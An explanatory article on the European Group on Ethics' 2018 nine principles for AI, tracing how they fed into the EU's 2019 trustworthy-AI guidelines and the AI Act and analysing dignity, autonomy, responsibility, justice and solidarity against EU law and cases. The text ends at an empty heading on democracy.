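# The nine ethical principles in the European Group on Ethics' 2018 statement on artificial intelligence

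## Who wrote the nine principles, and what authority did they have?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent body that advises the European Commission, the European Union's executive, on the ethics of new technology. On 9 March 2018 it issued a *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*, which closes with nine principles. They concern artificial intelligence, robots, and "autonomous" systems, meaning machines and programs that work without direct human control. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it held that only people are autonomous.

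The nine principles, in the order the statement lists them, are human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity, and solidarity; democracy; rule of law and accountability; security, safety, bodily and mental integrity; data protection and privacy; and sustainability.

The principles have never had the force of law. They mattered because the Commission's expert group on AI started from them in 2018. The group reworked them heavily and in 2019 published guidelines, which the EU's lawmakers later recalled in the AI Act, the binding regulation of 2024.

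### The EGE and its reasons for acting

The EGE dates from 1991 and advises the Commission's president, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Dutch university TU Delft. Fifteen members adopted the 2018 text. Christiane Woopen chaired the group, and Jeroen van den Hoven, who teaches at TU Delft, was the rapporteur, responsible for drafting. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the members as academics who specialise in the ethics of science and new technologies. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the Commission's later expert group.

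The EGE was concerned partly with the technology itself. In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from data, and the EGE wrote that people often could no longer follow or check the results. Its example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the human champion at the board game Go in a way nobody could fully explain. Software was already trading shares, talking to customers in call centres and classifying people without direct human control. The group saw open questions about safety, moral responsibility, law, democratic control and transparency. It also thought public debate was too narrow. Arguments about self-driving cars tended to focus on trolley problems, thought experiments in which every available choice costs lives. These leave out the earlier design decisions that led to the dilemma and the question of who gets to weigh the values at stake.

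The concern was also about who was supplying the answers. Some of the most prominent lists of principles came from industry, practitioners and professional bodies. The IEEE, an association of engineers, had a policy paper called *Ethically Aligned Design*. IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind had their own codes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had gathered hundreds of signatures for its 23 Asilomar AI Principles, mostly from scientists, AI researchers and industry. Some national governments had already legislated for self-driving cars, while others had yet to deal with the subject at all.

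The EGE called all this a "patchwork" and warned that it could lead to "ethics shopping", in which AI development and use move to regions with lower ethical standards. The group gave no example of a company that had moved for this reason. It also objected that if a few regions, disciplines or companies dominate the debate, everyone else's interests are likely to be left out.

### A proposal without legal force

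The EGE put its list under the heading "Ethical principles and democratic prerequisites" without saying which items were principles and which were prerequisites. It did not rank them, although dignity comes first and the group elsewhere describes it as the foundation of human rights. The EGE also asks how designers should weigh conflicting values and who should do the weighing, but leaves both questions open.

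The principles are not legally binding. The Commission published the statement and its staff helped to prepare it, but according to a notice at the front, the EGE is solely responsible for the contents, which should not be read as the Commission's official position. Non-binding principles were normal at the time. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 sets of AI guidelines by Corrêa and colleagues, classes 98% of them as soft law, meaning norms without legal force, and dates almost a third of them to 2018.

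The EGE presented the principles as a first step towards guidelines that could support global standards and legislation. It also asked the Commission to find out whether existing law could deal with the problems or whether the EU needed new instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says the field has no authoritative overviews, but mentions the statement as a "promising outline".

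Any authority the principles themselves have comes from the law behind them. The EGE wrote that it based them on the values in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Treaties are the agreements between member states that create the Union and define its powers. The Treaty on European Union lists the Union's values in Article 2: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. The other main treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, sets out in more detail what the Union may do. The Charter groups rights under six headings (dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice) and has had the same legal value as the Treaties since 2009. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It does not name private companies, which build most AI systems, among those it binds.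 Its rights apply to them mainly through legislation such as data protection law.

The EGE cited no article of the Treaties or the Charter for any of its nine principles, so any match between a principle and an article is the reader's inference. Some matches are easy to make because "human dignity", "democracy" and "rule of law" all appear in Article 2, while others take more interpretation.

### From nine principles to seven requirements

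On 9 March 2018, the day the EGE's statement was published, the Commission opened applications for an expert group on AI. It announced in the press release, which the Italian site Astrid reproduces, that the group's ethics guidelines would build on the statement. It told the future experts to consider fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and the application of the Charter.

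The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members and first met in June 2018. At that meeting, an EGE representative presented the statement, which Smuha calls the experts' first theoretical input. The expert group's brief was more practical than the EGE's. The Commission wanted to know what a developer should do to protect human autonomy, or what a company should put in place to be transparent. It had chosen members from industry, trade unions and consumer organisations as well as academia.

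Meanwhile AI4People, a project of twelve experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was trying to organise the growing number of principles. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) counted 47 principles across six documents: the EGE's statement, the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE's paper, a code from a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies, researchers and civil society groups. They compared these with the four standard principles of medical ethics, which are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. The two sets matched well but not completely, so they added a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

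Floridi and colleagues sorted the EGE's principles under all five of their own. They put human dignity and sustainability under beneficence, and thought the EGE's idea of sustainability was perhaps the widest interpretation of beneficence in any of the six documents. They put privacy under non-maleficence, along with responsibility, which they read as a warning against misuse. Autonomy and justice kept their names, and solidarity, which only the EGE included among the six, went under justice. Accountability, which the EGE had paired with the rule of law, became half of explicability.

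Floridi and colleagues argue that their five principles capture the meaning of all 47, but they do not place the EGE's principle of democracy, or the rule of law, under any of them. This may be because they modelled their scheme on medical ethics, which deals mainly with what a professional owes a patient and has no obvious place for public participation. The EGE wanted the public to have a say in the rules for AI. One of AI4People's twenty recommendations is for structured public consultation on AI policy.

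The High-Level Expert Group adopted AI4People's five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for consultation on 18 December 2018. The group credited the EGE with nine principles and AI4People with surveying those nine and 36 others, a total of 45, which is two fewer than AI4People's own count. It then set out the five as AI4People had proposed and justified them. The EGE's list therefore entered the draft largely through AI4People's summary of it.

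The draft kept democracy and the rule of law but placed them among the fundamental rights on which it based its ethical principles. The experts grouped these rights into five families. Human dignity was one, and democracy, justice and the rule of law together formed another. The experts then used the principles to develop ten requirements for AI systems, none of which was about democracy or the environment.

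The draft received more than 500 comments. The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They no longer include beneficence. Smuha counts its inclusion among the group's most controversial points and notes that the disagreement often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. The draft's ten requirements also became seven. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the first is human agency and oversight, and the second is technical robustness and safety. Next come privacy and data governance, then transparency, then diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The sixth is societal and environmental well-being, and the last is accountability.

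AI4People had placed two EGE principles, sustainability and dignity, under beneficence, which was later dropped. Sustainability moved to the sixth requirement, which also has a sub-heading on society and democracy. Dignity stayed among the underlying rights but lost little standing. The experts gave it as an example of an absolute right that nobody may balance against other interests, and they wrote that an AI system should not go ahead in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The EGE had asked for transparency as a part of autonomy, so that users could step in and stop a system, but by 2019 explicability was a separate principle with its own requirement.

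The 2019 guidelines are voluntary, like the EGE's statement. Some commenters accused the draft of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules. Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law. This is a fair defence of the experts, but it doesn't answer the complaint against the Commission. Two months after the guidelines came out, the group that wrote them advised the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect human lives.

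### How widely others shared the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the EGE's statement and the 2019 guidelines, and sorted their contents into eleven broad principles. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies issued 18. No principle appeared in all 84. The table compares the EGE's nine principles with the closest parts of the 2019 guidelines and the closest of the eleven principles. The matches are approximate because the eleven principles are divided differently from the EGE's nine.

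| EGE principle | Nearest place in the 2019 guidelines | Jobin and colleagues: nearest category, documents out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Underlying right | Dignity, 13 |
| Autonomy | Principle of human autonomy; human agency and oversight | Freedom and autonomy, 34 |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Responsibility, 60 |
| Justice, equity, and solidarity | Principle of fairness; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Justice and fairness, 68; solidarity, 6 |
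| Democracy | Underlying right; societal and environmental well-being | No category |
| Rule of law and accountability | Underlying right; accountability | Responsibility, 60 (includes accountability) |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Principle of prevention of harm; technical robustness and safety | Non-maleficence, 60 |
| Data protection and privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy, 47 |
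| Sustainability | Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, 14 |

Justice, safety, responsibility and privacy were thus common principles by 2019. Dignity, solidarity and sustainability were the EGE's unusual choices. Democracy was too diffuse to have its own category and was mentioned in passing, mostly in discussions of justice and transparency. Transparency was the most common category, with 73 documents, but it is not a heading among the EGE's nine. These figures show how many documents touch on a theme, not how much weight it gets in each, and Jobin and colleagues found large differences in what organisations meant by the same word.

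Later reviews have found largely similar priorities. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a 2026 preprint, covers 200 guidelines from 46 countries and finds transparency in 82.5% of them, fairness in 75.5% and sustainability in only 22%, compared with about 17% for sustainability in the 2019 survey. It includes no documents after 2022, so it cannot show how the AI Act or the spread of chatbots affected these priorities. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes an earlier literature review that added sustainability, dignity and solidarity to its results for completeness, although none of the studies it covered explicitly mentioned any of the three.

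*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines 13 AI instruments from supranational bodies. It codes six of them by hand, including the EU's 2019 guidelines and AI Act, and identifies 75 concepts, 18 of which occur in all six. It reports fundamental rights, which the EGE had chosen as its basis in 2018, among the key themes of both EU texts.

### The AI Act

Recital 27 of the AI Act, part of its preamble, refers to the 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven requirements, which it calls non-binding principles. It credits the High-Level Expert Group and does not mention the EGE. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so the EGE's principles gain no direct legal force from the recital, even by way of the guidelines. Those of the EGE's demands that have legal force get it from the Act's articles or from other laws.

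Those articles impose different duties depending on how risky a use is. They ban some practices outright, such as social scoring. They require transparency for others, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The most demanding rules are for high-risk systems, whose uses the Act lists as risky for health, safety or rights. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. General-purpose models, which are large and can be adapted by developers to many tasks, have their own rules.

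The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Most transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change, according to the law firm COBALT. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of two new bans. On the same day, the Act's transparency duty for synthetic images, sound, video and text began to apply to providers of older systems that generate such content.

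The long delay is for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Where the AI is part of a product, such as a medical device or a machine, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. CMS attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to countries' slowness in setting up national authorities.

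## What do human dignity, autonomy and responsibility require?

The first three principles on the EGE's list form one argument. People have a worth that machines lack, partly because they can choose the rules they live by. Machines cannot do this, so people must stay in control of them and answer for what machines do. EU lawmakers have since turned parts of all three principles into binding rules, most of them narrower than the EGE's wording.

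### Human dignity

The EGE defines human dignity as "the recognition of the inherent human state of being worthy of respect". Because this worth is inherent, people do not have to earn it and cannot lose it, whatever a computer calculates about them. The EGE also describes a "relational" side of dignity, which comes from our dealings with one another. It argues that people need to know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine, and that they should keep the right to decide which tasks to give to each.

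The closest legal source is Article 1 of the Charter: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The official explanation, reproduced on charter.humanrights.at, describes dignity as a right in itself and also "the real basis of fundamental rights". It follows that nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity, and that authorities must respect dignity even when they restrict a right. Neither the article nor the explanation mentions the relational side of dignity, so that seems to be the EGE's own addition.

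The EGE argued that human dignity requires limits on how algorithms classify people, especially people who don't know they are being classified, and legal limits on leading people to believe that a machine is human. It did not say where either limit should lie.

The second demand is now largely law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list dignity and personal autonomy among the reasons for the Act's transparency duties, after fraud, deception and harm to democratic processes. The guidelines are not binding, but in the Commission's interpretation, a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and a chatbot that children may use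 needs a notice they can understand. The Commission also interprets the duty as requiring AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or purchases, to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for.

The duty has exceptions. Providers do not have to disclose what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems for detecting crime are exempt. The duty also does not cover indirect contact, so a customer service employee can use AI to help write replies without telling the customer. Researchers testing whether people can tell a talking AI system from a human do not have to disclose which is which, as long as the system is used only for that research.

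Article 50 gives less support to the EGE's wish that people be able to reserve some tasks for humans. A caller learns that the voice is a machine but gains no right to speak to a person. Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by biometric features such as their faces, to inform the people exposed to it. This covers only a small part of the EGE's concern, which was algorithmic classification in general.

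### Social scoring and credit scores

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them differently according to the result. The EGE wrote that some countries, which it did not name, were experimenting with social scoring, and it compared the practice to a caste system. It objected that scoring creates "different kinds of people" where there are only people with different properties. For example, a late payment is one fact about a person, but if the resulting score also affects where that person can live, travel or work, the score starts to function as a rank.

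The comparison with caste shows what is wrong with letting one rating govern unrelated parts of life, although caste is inherited and a score can change. The AI Act has banned a similar practice since February 2025. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* covers systems that evaluate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads either to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers justified the ban partly by the danger to people's dignity, and the Commission understands it to cover companies as well as governments.

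Scoring as such remains legal, and the Commission accepts some credit scoring as legitimate. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the Commission's example of an unacceptable case, in which an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they qualify for life insurance.

A German case shows what protection people have against a credit score that the ban does not cover. A lender refused a woman a loan based on information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 7 December 2023.

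The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency that did know would not count as having made a decision.

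Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, such as a national law that permits the scoring and protects the people scored. The German court that referred the case doubted whether the German law met EU standards, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German court. If the exception rests on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. This is a practical version of the EGE's limit on algorithmic "determinations", although the Court reached it by interpreting data protection law, not by asking whether a score offends human dignity.

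### Is dignity too vague to decide cases?

The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden argued in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008) that courts agree on only a minimal core of what human dignity means, which is that every human being has intrinsic worth, that others must respect it, and that the state exists for the individual and not the other way round. Beyond that, judges in different countries use the same word to reach different results. In a well-known 2004 case, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the German city of Bonn to ban a laser game that simulated killing people, on the ground of human dignity, even though the game was legal in Britain.

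One reply is that the EGE was writing for policymakers, who can turn a broad value into specific rules before any case reaches a court. For example, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites dignity and personal autonomy as reasons to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers then had to decide what counts as a realistic image, how a provider can show consent, and when a provider is at fault for misuse by others. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images, or if the provider could foresee them and lacked reasonable safeguards.

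Much of McCrudden's argument holds even if this reply is right. Dignity gave lawmakers a reason to act, but the details came from elsewhere. The principle also doesn't settle whether a credit score should be legal, because some people would see any hidden rating as an insult to dignity and others would object only to its consequences. It is most useful in cases like non-consensual intimate images, where almost everyone agrees that there is a violation and the remaining questions are about how to stop it.

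### Autonomy and the word "autonomous"

Engineers call a car autonomous if it can drive without a driver. The EGE called this usage "somewhat of a misnomer". It wrote that autonomy in philosophy is the capacity of persons to make laws for themselves, which means forming their own norms, choosing between them and setting their own goals. This typically requires self-awareness and the ability to shape one's life by reasons and values. The EGE concluded that only human beings can be autonomous in this sense. Machines therefore cannot have the moral standing of a human person, however advanced they become, and nobody can shift moral responsibility to them.

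The first step mixes a definition with a factual claim. Even if autonomy requires self-awareness and values of one's own, whether a machine could ever have them is a separate question. The EGE says no future system could, but gives no evidence.

The step from autonomy to moral standing is also hard to reconcile with the EGE's account of dignity. A newborn baby cannot legislate for itself, and a person with advanced dementia may no longer be able to, but both have full human dignity because it is inherent. If human dignity comes from being human, machines lack it because they aren't human, and the argument about autonomy adds little. That argument also leaves open whether a machine could have some lesser standing, as animals do. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient beings whose welfare matters, and nobody thinks this depends on their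 making laws for themselves.

The EGE's argument about responsibility is stronger, though overstated. It says that responsibility cannot pass to technology in any sense, whether that means causing something, having to account for it, having to pay for damage, deserving praise or blame, or having the duties of a social role. But a machine can cause an accident, and the law already makes companies liable although they have no consciousness. The EGE is more convincing about blame and accountability. A braking system cannot justify what it did, and a manufacturer that could blame its software would have less reason to make it safe. These reasons are enough to support the demand that people stay responsible, even if machines might one day be conscious.

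The Charter has no article on autonomy. The 2019 guidelines link it to Article 1, on dignity, and Article 6, on the right to liberty and security. The link to Article 6 is loose, since that article mainly protects people against unlawful arrest and detention. Article 10, on freedom of thought and conscience, seems at least as close to the EGE's idea of people setting their own standards, but this is an interpretation that appears in neither the EGE's statement nor the guidelines.

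### Human control and manipulation

According to the EGE, autonomy requires that people can choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to machines, and that they have control over the systems and knowledge about them. Systems must also be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene or shut them down when they thought it morally necessary. Since transparency is meant to make intervention possible, a long technical explanation that helps nobody intervene would not meet the requirement, while a clear warning that a system is outside its limits might.

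This rests on the idea of "meaningful human control", which means that people, not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible. The EGE traced the idea to the debate on weapons and to the campaign group Article 36. According to the EGE, most states in United Nations talks in Geneva had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons that require no such control. It saw a wider use for the idea because the software in these weapons is not very different from civilian software. But it left open what makes control "meaningful", and it asked whether people might become "moral crumple zones", put into a system just to absorb liability when something goes wrong.

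People can exercise control before a machine acts, when they decide what to delegate, test the system and set its limits. The EGE's phrase "whether, when and how to delegate" allows for this. Such early control is the best reply to the objection that people cannot control machines that act faster than they can think. The EGE's own examples of these machines include software that trades shares in milliseconds and cars that brake to prevent a collision. Asking a driver to approve each emergency stop would defeat its purpose.

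Its focus on "users" is a bigger problem. In the SCHUFA case, the lender was the user of the score, and the woman who wanted the loan had delegated nothing to the system. A lender could have perfect control over its scoring system and still leave her with no control. Her situation falls under the EGE's broader principle of human freedom, but not under its specific demand for a power to intervene.

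Article 14 of the AI Act comes close to meeting that demand for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The duty applies only from December 2027, with the rest of the high-risk rules. The Act has no general equivalent for other systems, and it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, the field in which the call for meaningful human control began.

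Good oversight also depends on staff who understand AI. The Act originally required companies and other organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, so they must only take measures to support that understanding. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller businesses.

People can also lose control of their choices when a system influences them without their noticing. The EGE opposed AI that reduces people's options or knowledge "illegitimately and surreptitiously", although it put this under responsibility. The AI Act's ban on manipulation, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably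 impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines for breaking any of the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another example is an algorithm that targets people in poor areas with advertisements for predatory financial products. Nobody has to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the ban is based on the assumption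 that vulnerable people are less able to protect themselves. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under the general ban on manipulation.

Both bans in the AI Act apply only to practices that involve significant harm, a threshold the EGE's principle does not have. An app that quietly steers people towards slightly worse choices would conflict with the EGE's idea of autonomy but could be legal under the AI Act. Consumer law might still forbid it.

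### Responsibility

The EGE's third principle, responsibility, mainly concerns the purposes AI should serve. People should develop and use "autonomous" systems only in ways that serve "the global social and environmental good", as determined by "deliberative democratic processes", in which people discuss reasons before they decide. The systems should respect a plurality of human values and rights and widen access to knowledge and opportunities. The EGE also asked for a precautionary approach to misuse, research ethics, developers' accountability to society, and global academic cooperation.

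The principle may come from the Charter's preamble (European Union, 2016), which states that enjoying the Charter's rights brings duties towards other people, "the human community" and future generations. These duties match the principle's global scope, but a preamble creates no duty that anyone could enforce against an AI developer.

No existing body seems able to determine the good of the whole world by democratic deliberation. The EGE wanted the Commission to launch a wide public debate and the EU to lead it, but most of the world's people have no vote in the EU. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership and adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. However, its members are governments, some of them undemocratic, and the recommendation is not binding. Citizens can deliberate across borders on a small scale, as 100 people chosen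 by lottery from around the world did in the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, but the assembly had no power to decide policy.

The EGE wrote of "processes" in the plural, so perhaps each democracy could run its own process. The AI Act would then count as one result. This reading is more realistic, but it loses much of the meaning of "global". Democracies may disagree about what is good for the world, and their rules affect people who had no say in them. The AI Act, for instance, also binds providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it.

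Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete. The Treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with environmental policy, in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In 2000 the Commission took the view that it also covers the health of people, animals and plants. Applying it to AI in general extends it further. The usual objection is that caution can also harm people. If regulators hold back a good diagnostic program until they are sure of it, some patients will miss a diagnosis. The EGE's version allows for this objection because it rules out only "unacceptable" risks, and the Commission's approach calls for proportionate measures and for comparing the drawbacks of acting and not acting. But the EGE gives no test for which risks are acceptable.

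The European Commission has since applied precaution to AI more narrowly. In its guidelines on banned practices, it recommends a precautionary approach when it is unclear whether a system will seriously harm children or other vulnerable people. It reasons that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for these groups.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was more direct than the EGE about who should answer for harm. It unanimously adopted a recommendation on AI on 28 April 2017, the year before the EGE's statement. *Human rights in the robot age*, a report for the assembly, reproduces the text (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017). The recommendation places responsibility with human beings "no matter the circumstances". The creators, owners and managers of an AI system remain accountable for human rights violations committed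 with it, even if no person directly ordered the harmful action. The assembly also wanted every robot and AI system to stay under human control, and people to be able to withdraw any power they had given it.

The EGE agreed that nobody can shift responsibility to a machine but did not say who remains responsible. The assembly named three groups and rejected the excuse that the system had decided for itself. It did not explain how to divide responsibility among them, which matters when one company trains a system, another sells it and a third uses it. Neither its recommendation nor the EGE's statement was binding. Legal liability for damage is a separate matter.

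The AI Act leaves out much of the EGE's third principle, responsibility. It mostly exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Research ethics therefore depends largely on other laws and on universities and funders. The Act also does not require AI to serve the public good, so a company can sell a system that has no public benefit if the system isn't banned and meets the safety, transparency and rights rules that apply to it.

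## What do justice, democracy and the rule of law require?

The next three principles on the EGE's list cover how society shares the benefits and burdens of AI, who makes the rules for it, and what people can do when it harms them. EU law now deals with discrimination, political advertising and injuries from faulty software in some detail, but it does little to share the benefits of AI, especially with people outside the EU.

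### Justice, equity and solidarity

Under its fourth principle, "justice, equity, and solidarity", the EGE makes three demands. People should prevent discriminatory bias in data, or detect, report and neutralise it as early as possible. Everyone should have equal access to AI and a fair share of its benefits, within and between societies. People should also watch for the damage that detailed personal data can do to systems of mutual aid, such as social insurance and healthcare. These demands correspond roughly to the principle's three words, in order, although the EGE does not define the words separately and also uses "global justice" when it discusses access and benefits.

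The likely legal sources are in the European Union's Charter. Article 20 makes everyone equal before the law, and Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Article 34 recognises the entitlement to social security, Article 35 gives everyone a right of access to healthcare, and the preamble names solidarity among the Union's founding values. Jeroen van den Hoven, who drafted the EGE's statement, later drew some of these links in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020), which connects AI with Articles 21 and 34. The paper treats the articles as moral values for designers, so it does not predict what a court would decide.

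### Bias and the data needed to find it

Bias often comes from the records that developers use to train a system. If a company's managers used to prefer men, a hiring program trained on their decisions will probably prefer men too. Deleting the applicants' sex may not help, because other details, such as career breaks, can reveal it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also warn of newer kinds of discrimination, in which a system disadvantages people because of patterns in their data that have no direct connection to sex, ethnic origin or any other familiar ground.

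It is also hard to say when a developer has neutralised a bias, because reasonable tests of fairness can conflict. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into a low-risk group, of whom 10% would fail to repay, and a high-risk group, of whom 50% would, and refuses the high-risk group. The high-risk group includes 20 of 100 applicants from a rich district and 60 of 100 from a poor one. Each label is equally accurate in both districts, but the lender turns away 10 of the 82 people in the rich district who would have repaid (12%), and 30 of the 66 in the poor district (45%). It could narrow the gap by accepting some high-risk applicants from the poor district, but then it would treat people with the same risk differently. Statistics cannot settle which test matters more. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the people affected to help decide such questions while a system is being designed.

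Testing for bias can also conflict with privacy. To check whether its hiring program rejects applicants of one ethnic origin more often than others, a company has to know or estimate applicants' ethnic origin. EU data protection law generally forbids the use of such data, along with data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so companies can test for bias against women or older people more easily.

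Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added through the Digital Omnibus, creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to test for bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and nothing else, including anonymised data or artificial records, would work. They must pseudonymise the data (such as by replacing names with codes), control who sees it and keep it from other parties. They must also record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. Lawmakers gave the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias can shut some groups out of public services.

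In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that any such use remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that condition. The compromise does more to protect privacy than to uncover bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias from December 2027 at the earliest, and Article 4a doesn't require anyone else to look. A company that finds discrimination may have to fix it or pay for it, so some will prefer not to know. The rule against sharing the data may also keep out independent auditors, who have less reason than the company to overlook a problem.

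### Sharing the benefits

The EGE called for a global effort to spread the benefits of AI. It wanted to find new ways to share the gains from automation, make core AI technologies accessible, and provide training in science and technology for disadvantaged regions and groups. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union partly supports this by committing the Union to solidarity among peoples and the eradication of poverty in its relations with the wider world. But no EU law requires AI companies to share their profits or technology with poorer countries, and the EGE did not say who should pay.

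Other proposals are more concrete but less global. Floridi and colleagues suggested a European fund to help workers adjust to AI, modelled on the EU's existing fund for people who lose their jobs through globalisation. Taxpayers would pay for it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine public transport companies that could replace their whole fleet with self-driving vehicles at once. A gradual change would give drivers time to retrain, but employers would bear the cost because they would have to wait for some of their savings. Neither proposal would do much for a country that has no AI industry.

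### Solidarity and insurance

Suppose ten people buy health insurance. Nine have expected costs of €500 a year, and the tenth, who has a chronic illness, has expected costs of €10,500. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges each person €1,500, an equal share of the €15,000 total, leaving aside its own expenses and profit. Once it can predict each person's costs, it can charge nine of them €500 and the tenth €10,500. The total is the same, but nine people each save €1,000 and the tenth pays €9,000 more.

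An insurer that wants to keep the pool together may be unable to. If a competitor offers the nine healthy people a policy for €500, they have good reason to leave, and the one person left has to pay €10,500. This can happen even when the predictions are perfectly accurate, so solidarity needs protection beyond removing errors from the data. Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that algorithms assess people by comparing them with a statistical sample, not by what has happened to them, and that this can push people who are already struggling further to the margins.

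The usual objection is that pooling is unfair because it makes nine people subsidise one. This is a good argument where people choose their risks, since higher premiums give reckless drivers a reason to slow down. It is weaker for illness, which people mostly do not choose. Someone who costs €500 this year may be the one who costs €10,500 in ten years.

European law already forces insurers to pool some risks. In its 2011 Test-Achats ruling, the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Charter to stop insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Some national laws go further, such as the Dutch requirement that insurers charge everyone the same for the same basic health policy, whatever their health. Better predictions cannot raise a sick person's premium under such a system, but they might weaken healthy people's support for it.

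The AI Act does not require insurers to pool risks. Under the Act, AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance is high-risk, so providers will have to check it for bias. Insurers may still charge people according to their predicted costs. Articles 34 and 35 of the Charter do not prevent this either, because both leave the conditions largely to national law.

Of the six documents Floridi and colleagues compared, only the EGE's statement defended solidarity. They suggested this was because the EGE is a European body. That can't fully explain it, because another of the six was a code from a House of Lords committee, and the UK was still in the EU. The EGE's decision to start from the Charter, which has a whole chapter on solidarity, may have mattered more.

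### Democracy

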